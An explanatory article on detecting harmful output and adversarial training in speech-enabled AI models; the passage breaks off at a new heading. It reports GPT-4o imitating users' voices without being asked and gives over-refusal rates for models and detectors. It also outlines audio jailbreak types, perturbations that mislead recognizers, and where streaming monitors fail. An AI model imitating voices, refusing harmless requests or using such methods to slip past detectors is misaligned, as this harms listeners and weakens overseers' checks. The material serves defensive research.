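# Detecting harmful output before delivery and adversarial training in speech-enabled generative models

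## How speech models produce an answer and where it can be checked

Speech-enabled generative models are AI systems that take speech as input, produce it as output, or do both. Examples include the voice assistants on phones, the spoken modes of chatbots, and the automated agents that answer customer-service lines. These models can produce much the same harmful material as a text chatbot, such as instructions for a crime. They can also cause harm that text cannot, such as by answering in a real person's voice without that person's consent.

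Developers protect listeners by detecting harmful responses and by training the model to produce fewer of them. A detector, or guardrail, is a classifier that scores a request or a response for harm, so the system can hold back a harmful response or cut it off partway. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals. Adversarial training uses inputs that an attack has just altered to defeat the current model, paired with safe responses. What detection and training can do depends heavily on how a speech model produces an answer.

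### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a driver takes about four seconds to ask a voice assistant, "I've locked my keys in my car, how do I get in?"

The older design is the cascade, a chain of three programs. A speech recognizer turns the audio into text, a text language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesizer reads the answer aloud. The system also has to detect when the driver has finished talking, and the traditional rule is crude. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of the turn.

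Most practical spoken systems are still cascades, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which also gives the usual criticism that their delays add up because the stages run one after another. Good engineering can reduce the delay. For example, *X-Talk* (2025), an open-source cascade, answers in under a second.

The cascade is convenient for safety work because the question and the answer both exist as text before the driver hears a sound, so any detector built for text chatbots will run on them. However, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that transcription strips away accent, emotion and speaking style, and passes its own errors to later stages. If the driver is whispering while a car alarm sounds, the language model gets the same twelve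 words as it would otherwise.

An end-to-end model processes the audio without a separate transcription step. It usually has three parts: an encoder that turns sound into vectors, a projector that fits those vectors to the language model, and the language model itself (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, 2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes one such system in enough detail to follow the driver's question all the way through it.

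The system first resamples the audio to 16,000 values a second, so four seconds become 64,000 numbers. From these it computes a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is in each of 128 frequency bands, with one column for every 10 milliseconds, or 400 in total. The encoder then downsamples (shortens) the sequence sixteenfold to 25 vectors, each covering about 160 milliseconds of speech. A language model that the Qwen team calls the Thinker takes in these vectors and generates the answer as text. It computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, at every layer for every position in the input and output. A second model, the Talker, converts the Thinker's output into speech tokens, which are integers standing for short slices of sound, and a small network turns those into a waveform piece by piece.

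The smaller version can output its first sound after 235 milliseconds and the larger one after 435. These are theoretical figures for a single user; with eight users at once, the larger version needs 955 milliseconds. A check that delayed the first sound by 200 milliseconds would nearly double the smaller version's single-user wait.

A spoken passage contains many more speech tokens than words. Mimi, a widely used scheme that Lu and colleagues describe, encodes each second of audio as 12.5 frames of eight tokens, so ten seconds of speech take 1,000 tokens. The first token in each frame carries roughly what the speaker is saying, and the other seven carry acoustic detail. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the language model predicts audio tokens, 25 a second, and a decoder turns them into a waveform. If a model like this doesn't write text first, a text detector can't check its output until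 a speech recognizer has transcribed it. Other models take speech as input but produce only text. The models that Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) trained in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* are of this type, so their results cover only text output.

A speech model can work much like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with cascades built around matching language models and found Ultravox almost indistinguishable from its cascade. Ultravox's hidden states held text-like representations, which the model relied on to produce its answers. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. The models also kept information about tone of voice but made little use of it.

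If many speech models transcribe internally, refusals learned from text should carry over to speech, and to a fair extent they do. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that 95% of the model's responses to a set of text safety tests were "not unsafe", compared with 93% when OpenAI converted the same tests to audio. However, the audio was clean synthetic speech, which is presumably easier to handle than other speech, and OpenAI graded only a transcript of each reply.

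### Four places to put a check

The earliest place to check is the request. A detector can score the driver's audio, or a transcript of it, before the model generates anything. But the request is only limited evidence of what the response will contain. The question about the car is innocent if the owner asks it and less so if a thief does, and the model might recommend a locksmith either way.

The next place to check is the model's hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as harmfulness from these vectors. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds little computation, but whoever runs it needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents a speech model through an ordinary interface generally doesn't have that access.

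When a model produces its answer as text, that text is the most natural thing to check. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor, notes that the split between Thinker and Talker lets outside modules, including safety filters, intervene on the text before the Talker speaks it. But the text is generated gradually, and in the small open model of the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), playback can begin before the text is complete. A filter that waits for the whole text delays playback. The alternative is streaming detection, in which the filter judges fragments of the text as they arrive.

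A streaming detector has more time to check speech when the system generates it further ahead of what the listener is hearing. The larger Qwen3.5-Omni model, serving one user, needs about 0.19 seconds to generate a second of speech. A twenty-second answer is therefore ready after roughly four seconds, when the driver has heard only the opening. This gives a detector ample time to check the later sentences but almost none to check the first.

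The finished audio is the last place to check, and the only one where a detector can examine the sound the listener will hear. Checking it requires either a classifier that works on waveforms or a recognizer that turns the speech back into text. OpenAI used both for GPT-4o. It ran its existing text moderation over transcripts of what the user and the model said, and used a separate classifier to compare the output voice with the approved ones.

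### Taking turns and talking at once

All of this assumes a turn-based (half-duplex) conversation, in which the assistant speaks after the driver finishes. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can stop when the user interrupts and take an "uh-huh" as encouragement to carry on.

*D2* (2026), a method for converting turn-based models to full-duplex ones, formally defines the difference between the two. A dialogue is a sequence of pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), where Xᵢ is a piece of user audio and Yᵢ is the model's output for it. In a turn-based model, each Xᵢ is a complete turn. In a full-duplex model, it is a short chunk, as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds in D2, and in every chunk the model either speaks or stays silent. The model in the *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026) implements this choice with special tokens. It repeatedly emits one that means "listening" while the user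 talks, a second to begin its own turn, and a third to stop speaking when the user interrupts.

Most speech models were still turn-based in late 2025, according to the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025). Full-duplex models, such as GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT, have since reached ordinary users. OpenAI has also opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

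Full-duplex conversation makes checking harder in at least two ways. The request is never final, because the user can add a detail such as "it's not actually my car" while the model is answering. The model also can't generate as far ahead, because what it should say next depends on what the user does, so the detector has little time to check speech before the user hears it. Interruptions may also make the model's output less safe. OpenAI saw anecdotal signs of this while testing GPT-4o, with both deliberate and accidental interruptions.

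### Harm in the words, the voice and the sounds

The familiar kind of harm is in the words, as when an assistant explains how to break into a stranger's car. The voice can also be harmful, even when the words are fine. In testing, OpenAI saw rare cases where GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. Non-speech sounds could also be harmful, such as a realistic scream in the middle of a bedtime story, which would leave no trace in an ordinary transcript. Some harm arises only from a combination. A wrong election date is a mere mistake in a generic assistant voice but becomes more serious in a copy of a well-known politician's voice. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) divides the risks in roughly this way.

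Tone, pitch and volume can also make abusive words more hurtful or the intent behind them plainer, according to earlier research summarized in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025). None of these cues is enough on its own to show that output is harmful. Films contain sirens and history lessons contain offensive words, and a detector that blocks them for that reason is wrong.

### Kinds of attack

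Some harmful responses follow from a plain request and others from a jailbreak, an input built to make a safety-trained model produce what it should refuse. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts known attacks by where they interfere. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says, for example by placing the request inside a story. Acoustic attacks change how the speaker says it, in accent, emotion or apparent age. Signal attacks change the waveform, either with ordinary audio processing or with a perturbation, a small and often barely audible change chosen to alter the model's response. Embedding attacks target the tokens or vectors inside the system. The most precise perturbations come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and its gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change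 the output. Such access is realistic for a model anyone can download but much less so for one on a company's servers. Luo and colleagues argue that continuous vectors preserve more of the nuance in a voice and so give an attacker more to work with, while discrete tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter for safety.

### Counting the errors

Studies of these defenses use a few measures, which are easiest to define with invented numbers. In the example here, a detector scores 200 responses, 40 of which are harmful.

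| | Detector blocks | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless responses | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the detector blocks, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Precision is the share of blocked responses that are harmful, 36 of 44, or 82%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the detector blocks, 8 of 160, or 5%.

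Precision depends on how common harm is, and test sets usually contain far more of it than real traffic does. If the same detector screens 100,000 responses of which 100 are harmful, it blocks 90 of those and 4,995 harmless ones, and its precision drops below 2%. OpenAI reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 for GPT-4o's voice classifier in English, and the recall figure is more likely to hold in real traffic than the precision figure.

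Other measures describe how the model, or the whole system, performs under attack. Suppose 100 harmful spoken requests produce 30 unsafe responses. Alexos and colleagues define the safety rate as (N − N_unsafe) / N, where N is the number of responses, which gives 70%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues count every unsafe response as a success, so their rate is 30%, and the two rates add up to 100%. *SpeechGuard* (2024), an early study of perturbations against speech models, counts only unsafe responses that are also relevant to the question. If six of the 30 unsafe responses are irrelevant, its attack success rate is 24%, but the safety rate is still 70%.

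The relevance condition is needed because speech models mishear questions. One model in *SpeechGuard* was asked about laundering money and gave an answer about lending money. That response counts as safe, so a model that misheard everything could score very well on safety. Alexos and colleagues therefore also report a relevance rate, the share of responses that address the question.

A further weakness is the grading, which researchers often leave to another language model. Alexos and colleagues had people label 100 question-and-response pairs and found that their automatic judge caught 65% of the responses the people considered unsafe. If it raised no false alarms, such a judge would find about 20 of the 30 unsafe responses above and put the safety rate near 80%. Comparisons between models graded by the same judge are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

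The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request or a detector blocks a harmless response. Feng and colleagues call the share of harmless requests that are refused the benign refusal rate. If 6 of 50 are refused, the rate is 12%. In OpenAI's audio tests, GPT-4o over-refused 18% of the time. Any defense can reach a perfect safety rate by refusing everything, so a safety rate is of little use without an over-refusal rate.

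### Why developers use both

Adversarial training adds no separate step to the conversation, and it can teach the model to give a useful refusal instead of a harmful answer or a sudden silence. But it only makes harmful responses less likely, and correcting a mistake requires training the model again. A detector catches some of the harmful responses that remain, and its operator can update it without changing the speech model, but it adds delay and false alarms.

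OpenAI used both training and an output check to keep GPT-4o from imitating users' voices. It trained the model on a set of approved voices, but the model still imitated users occasionally. OpenAI acknowledged this as a remaining weakness and relied on the voice classifier to end the conversation when it happened. OpenAI's later full-duplex models also combine safety training with checks on inputs and outputs, according to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Luo and colleagues recommend layered defenses across the field, partly because they find research on attacks well ahead of research on protection.

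If a trained model produces harmful answers to 10% of attacks and a detector catches 90% of those answers, 1% of attacks succeed, provided the two fail independently. Independence is doubtful when, for example, a request detector shares an audio encoder with the model, because the same perturbation can mislead both. Combining the two also blocks more harmless requests. If the model refuses 5% of them and the detector blocks 5% of the remaining answers, almost 10% of harmless requests go unanswered.

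## Classifying the words of a response

The simplest output detector uses only the words of an answer, not the sound. Suppose the driver asks a follow-up question, and the assistant prepares an answer explaining how to start a car without its key. The detector obtains the text of the answer and runs a classifier on it. The classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, perhaps 0.81 for illicit advice, 0.04 for violence and almost nothing for the rest. The detector then compares each score with the operator's threshold for that category. If the threshold for illicit advice is 0.7, the system blocks the answer and plays a refusal. If every score had been below its threshold, the system would have played the answer.

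### Scores and thresholds

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service of this kind. For each text, it returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes-or-no result and a confidence score for each of 13 categories. Another field shows whether a score applies to text, an image or both. The categories cover harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, along with more specific versions such as threatening harassment and sexual content involving minors. None covers false information, so the service would not flag a wrong election date.

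The service accepts text and images but not audio, so the developer of a voice assistant has to supply a transcript. Developers can also request scores together with a generated response. The language model then generates its answer as usual, and the developer's program decides what to do with it. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only when the whole text is ready, which is too late for an assistant that has already started speaking.

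OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that a refusal can trigger a flag, because it often mentions the harmful thing it is refusing to help with. Blocking every flagged text would therefore sometimes throw away a good refusal. The moderation step can also return an error, so developers have to decide in advance whether the assistant may speak an unchecked answer.

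A single threshold for all categories would work badly, because the classifier is much better at some than at others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered, and a perfect classifier has an area of 1. The moderation model scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.747 for illicit advice, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The area tends to be smaller for categories that are rare in the test data, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an operator who wants to catch 90% of threatening harassment should expect many more false alarms than one who wants to catch 90% of sexual content.

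The consequences of mistakes also differ by category. An AI history tutor, for example, needs a high threshold for violence and a low one for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that thresholds based on its scores may need recalibration.

### Where the text comes from

The text of a response is easy to obtain in a cascade. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends a cascade to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages. They can run a check before the language model answers, and generate speech only after the system has an approved answer. The text is also easy to obtain in a text-to-speech system, because it is the input.

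Whether an end-to-end model produces text that a detector can classify depends on the model's design. Some models, such as Qwen3.5-Omni, generate text as a step toward producing speech, and a detector can classify that text. OpenAI's Realtime interface, which gives developers access to end-to-end models, always supplies a transcript with the audio it returns, according to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference. The output checks in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* run on this transcript. However, an interrupted response doesn't keep a final transcript, so a check that waits for one could miss what the user heard before interrupting.

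If the model supplies no text, transcribing the finished audio takes time and introduces errors, but the transcript is based on what the listener will hear. A transcript from the model itself could differ from the audio. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* tells developers to check the audio itself if they need the model to speak a disclosure word for word, such as a notice that the call may be recorded.

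Transcripts of the user's speech are even less dependable. In the Realtime interface, the speech model processes the user's audio directly while a separate recognizer transcribes it. The two can interpret the same sentence differently, so OpenAI calls the transcript a "rough guide". The transcript may also arrive after the model has started to answer. A request check that relies on it could therefore evaluate a sentence slightly different from the one the model is answering, and finish too late to block the opening words. Developers can keep the model from speaking before the check finishes by turning off automatic responses and starting each response after the check, but users then wait longer.

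### How OpenAI moderated GPT-4o

In 2024 OpenAI moderated GPT-4o's conversations by checking transcripts of both sides. If either transcript contained harmful language in certain high-severity categories, the system blocked the response.

OpenAI applied a stricter rule to erotic and violent speech. The system blocked the response if the transcript of the request contained erotic or violent language, regardless of what the model would have answered. OpenAI reasoned that such material may be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written.

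A rule like this doesn't need an output transcript, so it can act before the model produces any audio. But it also blocks harmless answers. For example, it might block an explanation of the plot of *Macbeth* when a student asks about the murders in the play. It also misses violent answers to innocent requests, which only the general check on the output could catch.

As of July 2026, OpenAI checks the inputs and outputs of its full-duplex GPT-Live models during the conversation. When the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

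### Refusal and moderation in text-to-speech systems

A text-to-speech system that reads out anything it receives can produce hate speech in a pleasant, anonymous voice. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* measured how often five text-to-speech systems refused to read harmful comments aloud, trying each comment ten times on each system. The test used 413 English comments from YouTube and Reddit and 881 Chinese comments from Chinese social media.

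| System | English: attempts refused | English: comments refused all ten times | Chinese: attempts refused | Chinese: comments refused all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IndexTTS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% | 80.1% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% | 9.2% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Google TTS and IndexTTS are conventional synthesizers with no safety training, and they never refused. The other three systems use large audio-language models, which can refuse, but their refusal rates varied. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused 87% of attempts in English and 36% in Chinese, probably because developers have more English material for safety training. GPT-4o-mini-tts, which OpenAI built on the same model for reading text aloud, refused about half as often in English and never in Chinese. The researchers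 suspect that the extra fine-tuning for reading aloud weakened the safety training.

The refusals were also inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused about a third of the attempts in Chinese, but it refused only one in sixteen comments on all ten attempts. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to the same request again.

It isn't obvious that a text-to-speech system should always refuse to read harmful text aloud. A blind person who receives an abusive message may well want a screen reader to read it out. A separate moderation step makes it easier to set different rules for different uses, because the operator can change a threshold without retraining the synthesizer.

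The researchers tested moderation in two places, using a small set of 62 harmful sentences and outputs that they had obtained from GPT-4o-mini-audio by deliberately evading its safeguards. The first place was a platform to which someone uploads the finished audio. They transcribed the audio with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, and ran OpenAI's moderation service on the transcript. This caught at least 66% of the harmful audio for every method of evasion. Detection fell considerably when they first added inaudible changes to mislead the recognizer, as an uploader could.

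The researchers then tested moderation by the provider, which can check the text that the model produces along with its speech before releasing either. This caught between 57% and 93% of harmful responses, depending on the method of evasion. Users can't alter the audio before this check, which is its advantage. The figures don't show that the model's own text is more accurate than a good transcript of untouched audio. The researchers found that OpenAI hadn't added this check to the models they tested, even though it had described output moderation for GPT-4o in ChatGPT a year earlier. A company's own app may therefore have protections that are missing when outside developers use a related model.

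They also tried a leading deepfake detector, which recognized no more than 25% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's speech as synthetic. A better detector would not help a voice assistant, since everything the assistant says is synthetic.

### How recognition errors affect a judge

A detector that relies on a speech recognizer inherits its mistakes. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026), presented at ICML, measured how much those mistakes matter and whether a judge does better if it also gets the audio.

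The dataset started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations in English, each three to ten turns long. For every turn, GPT-4o wrote 40 harmful replacements, one for each combination of eight categories and five levels of severity. The categories included hate, self-harm and deception. Severity ranged from a barely noticeable hint of negativity at level 1 to explicit violence or something comparably dangerous at level 5. A speech synthesizer then spoke each replacement in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 conversations, each differing from a harmless one in exactly one turn.

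To check that the altered turns were harmful, five people rated each of 160 conversations, with access to both the audio and the text. They marked 97% of the harmful conversations as unsafe, including 90% of those at level 1 and all at levels 3 to 5. They also marked 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe. The raters knew they were looking for safety problems, which may have made them too suspicious. When they agreed that a conversation was unsafe, their severity rating was within one level of the intended one 83.5% of the time.

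The judges were six audio-language models and one text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each gave a conversation a safety score from 0 to 1. If s₀ is a judge's average score for the harmless conversations and sᵢ its average at severity level i, the drop at that level is

Δᵢ = s₀ − sᵢ.

Ivry and Watanabe define sensitivity as the smallest of the five drops. If a judge's average score is 0.80 for harmless conversations and 0.55 for harmful ones at the severity level it finds hardest to detect, its sensitivity is 0.25. A negative value means that at some level the judge rated harmful conversations as safer than harmless ones. They use "specificity" unusually, to mean the share of the ten pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order.

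Given exact transcripts, the text-only judge did best, with a sensitivity of 0.457 and a specificity of 0.941. In the same analysis, the three audio-language models tested first reached sensitivities of only 0.23 to 0.28, even with the type of input that suited them best. A text judge is therefore a strong choice when the exact words are available, as they are in a cascade.

Transcription errors reduced the text judge's sensitivity from 0.457 to 0.282 when the transcripts came from the large version of Whisper, although Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words in the harmful turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe attribute this to the harm often depending on very few words, so that one mistake can remove the evidence. Specificity hardly changed, at 0.924, so the judge still ranked the severity levels well.

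That explanation is probably incomplete. The smaller version of Whisper made nearly three times as many errors (5.3%), but the judge's sensitivity was slightly higher with it, at 0.288. If wrong words were the whole problem, sensitivity should have been lower. Perhaps the recognizers also changed something else, such as how the text was divided into turns. The prompt that worked best also differed between exact and recognized transcripts. An operator should test a detector with the recognizer it will actually use, because a low word error rate does not guarantee that the detector will work well.

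The large Whisper model mistranscribed 2.8% of words in turns about self-harm but only 1.5% in turns about harassment. One remedy is to train the classifier on imperfect transcripts, which Kang and colleagues found made the text component of AudioGuard more robust.

### Whether a judge should hear the audio

The obvious alternative is to give the judge the sound. This helped less than one might hope. Ivry and Watanabe compared all six audio-language models with exact transcripts, with audio and with both, and found these sensitivities:

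| Judge | Transcript | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2-10B | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.037 | −0.064 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | −0.015 | 0.011 | −0.114 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −0.126 | −0.158 | −0.109 |

Only Qwen2.5-Omni clearly gained from audio, and it was poor at ordering the severity levels. I wouldn't

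 read much into the smaller differences, because the paper's two analyses disagree about Qwen2-Audio: its sensitivity with both inputs is −0.114 here and 0.231 in the earlier analysis. Most of these models are also small or well behind those of late 2026, and newer judges may do better.

Audio helped more within particular categories. Averaged across models, specificity for hate rose from about 0.54 with transcripts alone to 0.71 with both inputs, and for deception from 0.61 to 0.76. Ivry and Watanabe also played the audio backward in slices of 160 milliseconds, which destroys the words but keeps the rhythm and loudness. Some effects of tone on the scores survived, so these judges do respond to how people speak, but this didn't reliably improve their verdicts.

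Changing the prompt could shift a judge's sensitivity by as much as 0.4, about as much as changing the model. Sensitivity also depended on the position of the harmful turn. For the text judge with exact transcripts, it differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether that turn came first or last. Scoring each turn separately would reduce this problem but could miss harm that builds up over several turns. The benchmark can't measure that kind of harm because it alters only one turn at a time. Its synthetic speech also has fewer accents, interruptions and background noises than real conversation, so the benchmark may understate both recognition errors and the value of audio.

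### When the sound changes the right decision

Some decisions can't be made from the words alone. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests this with VoxParity, a set of 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but a change in the sound changes the correct action. In one, a caller agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday, but the agent should put the disconnection on hold if a medical monitor is beeping in the background. VoxParity tests how agents act on callers' requests, so it is only indirect evidence about checking a model's output, but a transcript leaves out the sound in both cases.

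Whisper's transcripts lost 35 of the 36 second voices and 11 of the 13 background sounds. A cascade working from these transcripts carried out the routine request in 58% of the calls where the sound required a more protective response. The 28 systems that received the audio directly still did so in 41%. In the disconnection scenario, all four leading systems recognized the monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold.

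Hearing the cue is therefore not enough, and a written description of it can work well. When Mangla added a description of the caller's delivery to the transcript, a text-only model chose correctly in 76% of emotional calls where the instructions didn't state the relevant rule. No audio system exceeded 57% without such a description. The descriptions came from the specifications for the recordings, so 76% is an upper bound; a real system would have to produce its own and would make mistakes. Even so, it might help for a detector to give a text judge a transcript with notes such as "mocking tone" or "second voice in the background".

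How much tone matters when classifying output depends on the speech model. If a cascade reads every answer in the same neutral voice, tone will rarely change the verdict, and the exact text is enough to detect most harms in the words. An expressive end-to-end model can say "well done" sincerely or with contempt, and the transcript is the same in both cases.

### False alarms when harm is rare

When harmful responses are rare, most of the responses a detector flags are false alarms, even after its false positive rate is cut from 5% to 1%. If a service produces 100,000 responses and 0.1% of them are harmful, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate will flag about 95 harmful responses and 999 harmless ones.

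| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 95 responses correctly and 999 wrongly, so its precision is 95 out of 1,094, or 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of responses that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

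For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or one harmless response in 1,050. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but also lets more harmful responses through.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation with 20 responses is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

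A second, slower classifier can remove many of the false flags. Suppose it re-examines only the 1,094 flagged responses and confirms the flag on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 86 correct flags and 50 false ones remain, which raises precision to 63% and lowers overall recall to about 86%. Only 1% of responses have to wait for the second check. The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes, and they may well make the same mistakes if they read the same faulty transcript.

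The operator can also match the action to the strength of the evidence. If the service ended the call at every flag from the first classifier, it would hang up on users 999 times because of harmless responses. A brief pause or a rephrased answer does much less damage when the flag is wrong, so it can have a lower threshold than ending the call.

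## Stopping a response while it is being spoken

If a detector judges only complete answers, the operator of a voice assistant must either delay each answer or play it before it has been checked. Suppose the driver gets a 50-word answer about the locked car. At 150 words a minute, the answer takes 20 seconds to say. The larger Qwen3.5-Omni model needs almost four seconds to generate that much speech, so the driver would wait at least that long in silence if the operator held the answer back for checking. With a model that generates speech only as fast as it plays, the wait would be at least 20 seconds. If the operator instead plays the answer immediately and checks it at the end, the driver hears nearly four seconds of a harmful answer from the faster model before the verdict, and all of it from the slower one.

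Chatbots that display text as they write it have the same problem. It is worse for a voice assistant, which can't take back a sentence the driver has heard, whereas a chatbot can at least delete text the user hasn't read yet. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the period before the verdict an "exposure window". *PGuard* (2026), which presents a detector that reads the language model's hidden states, gives much the same reason for checking during generation.

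Streaming detection shortens this window. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design. The detector receives the user's request at the same time as the language model and labels the request. If the conversation continues, the detector also labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as soon as the model generates it. The surrounding program can interrupt the answer at any point.

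### Why fragments mislead a detector

Rerunning a detector trained on complete answers each time a response grows wastes computation, because the detector rereads everything from the beginning. It is also inaccurate, because fragments don't look like the answers the detector learned from. For example, "You could smash the window" may look like bad advice until the response continues with "but a locksmith would be cheaper".

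Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much this shortcut reduces accuracy. They trained four detectors on complete answers and tested each on complete answers and on partial answers of increasing length. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

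| Detector | Macro F1, complete | Macro F1, growing | Harmless answers flagged, complete | Harmless answers flagged, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 | 88.8 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 | 87.8 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 78.6 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The detectors did worse on fragments mostly because of false alarms. Three of the four caught slightly more of the harmful answers that way, but all four flagged far more harmless ones. This is probably partly because a detector that judges an answer 400 times has 400 chances to make a mistake. The researchers tuned how confident a detector had to be and how many flags it needed before stopping an answer. Three of the four detectors ended up at the strictest values allowed, so even stricter settings might have narrowed the gap.

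The mismatch can also delay detection. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector with and without partial answers. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the version trained only on complete answers caught 61% of harmful answers within their first two sentences, while the version also trained on partial answers caught 89%.

The StreamSafe test set includes the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, where harmful subjects can come up for innocent reasons. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of the harmless responses in StreamSafe at some point, while the streaming version flagged 13%.

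### Counting harmful tokens

Li and colleagues' remedy is the Streaming Content Monitor, a detector they trained to score individual tokens. Training it required a label for every token, which would be very expensive to get from people. So they had a language model label each sentence in about 29,000 answers, and then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. This method is crude, since it marks "lunch" as harmful in "break into the car after lunch", but it worked better than two subtler methods they tried.

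The monitor is a small language model with a classifier in place of its usual output layer. For each token, it computes a vector from the request and the answer so far, and the classifier turns the vector into a probability of harm. During training, a second classifier judges the whole answer from the vector at the last token. The training loss, which the training process tries to make as small as possible, has three parts:

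L = αL_token + (1 − α)L_whole + βL_logic.

The first two penalize wrong judgments about tokens and about whole answers, and α and β set the balance between the parts. The third penalizes contradictions between the two classifiers. If h is the probability that the whole answer is harmful and m is the highest score of any token in it, then

L_logic = −log(1 − h + hm).

Suppose h is 0.9 but the highest token score is only 0.2. The expression in brackets is then 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9 instead, the expression rises to 0.91 and the penalty falls to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. Removing this penalty lowered the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 97.9 to 92.5, though the other two sizes lost only about one point.

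After training, the researchers remove the whole-answer classifier. The monitor counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the answer when the count reaches k. The best value in their tests was k = 4. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where mistaken interruptions are more annoying. The count never resets, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach k than a short one.

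The three sizes of the monitor scored between 95.6 and 97.9 macro F1 on incomplete answers and needed, on average, the first 18% of a harmful answer's tokens to detect it. They stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. The two smaller versions came within 0.3 points of detectors that read complete answers. The largest beat its counterpart by almost five points, but that counterpart was the worst of the whole-answer detectors, so the gap overstates the monitor's advantage.

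Some of this early success may come from the request rather than the answer. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in the dataset followed a harmless request. A detector that ignored the answers and flagged every reply to a harmful request would be right 79% of the time.

A small percentage of a spoken answer can also last a long time. The harmful answers average 416 words, or about two minutes and 46 seconds of speech. Eighteen percent of that is 75 words, or 30 seconds. Voice assistants usually give shorter answers, and the first 18% may include a harmless introduction. A system that generates speech well ahead of playback could also stop the answer before the listener heard much of it. But a full-duplex model can't generate far ahead, and it could give a lot of bad advice in 30 seconds.

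### Forecasting the rest of the answer

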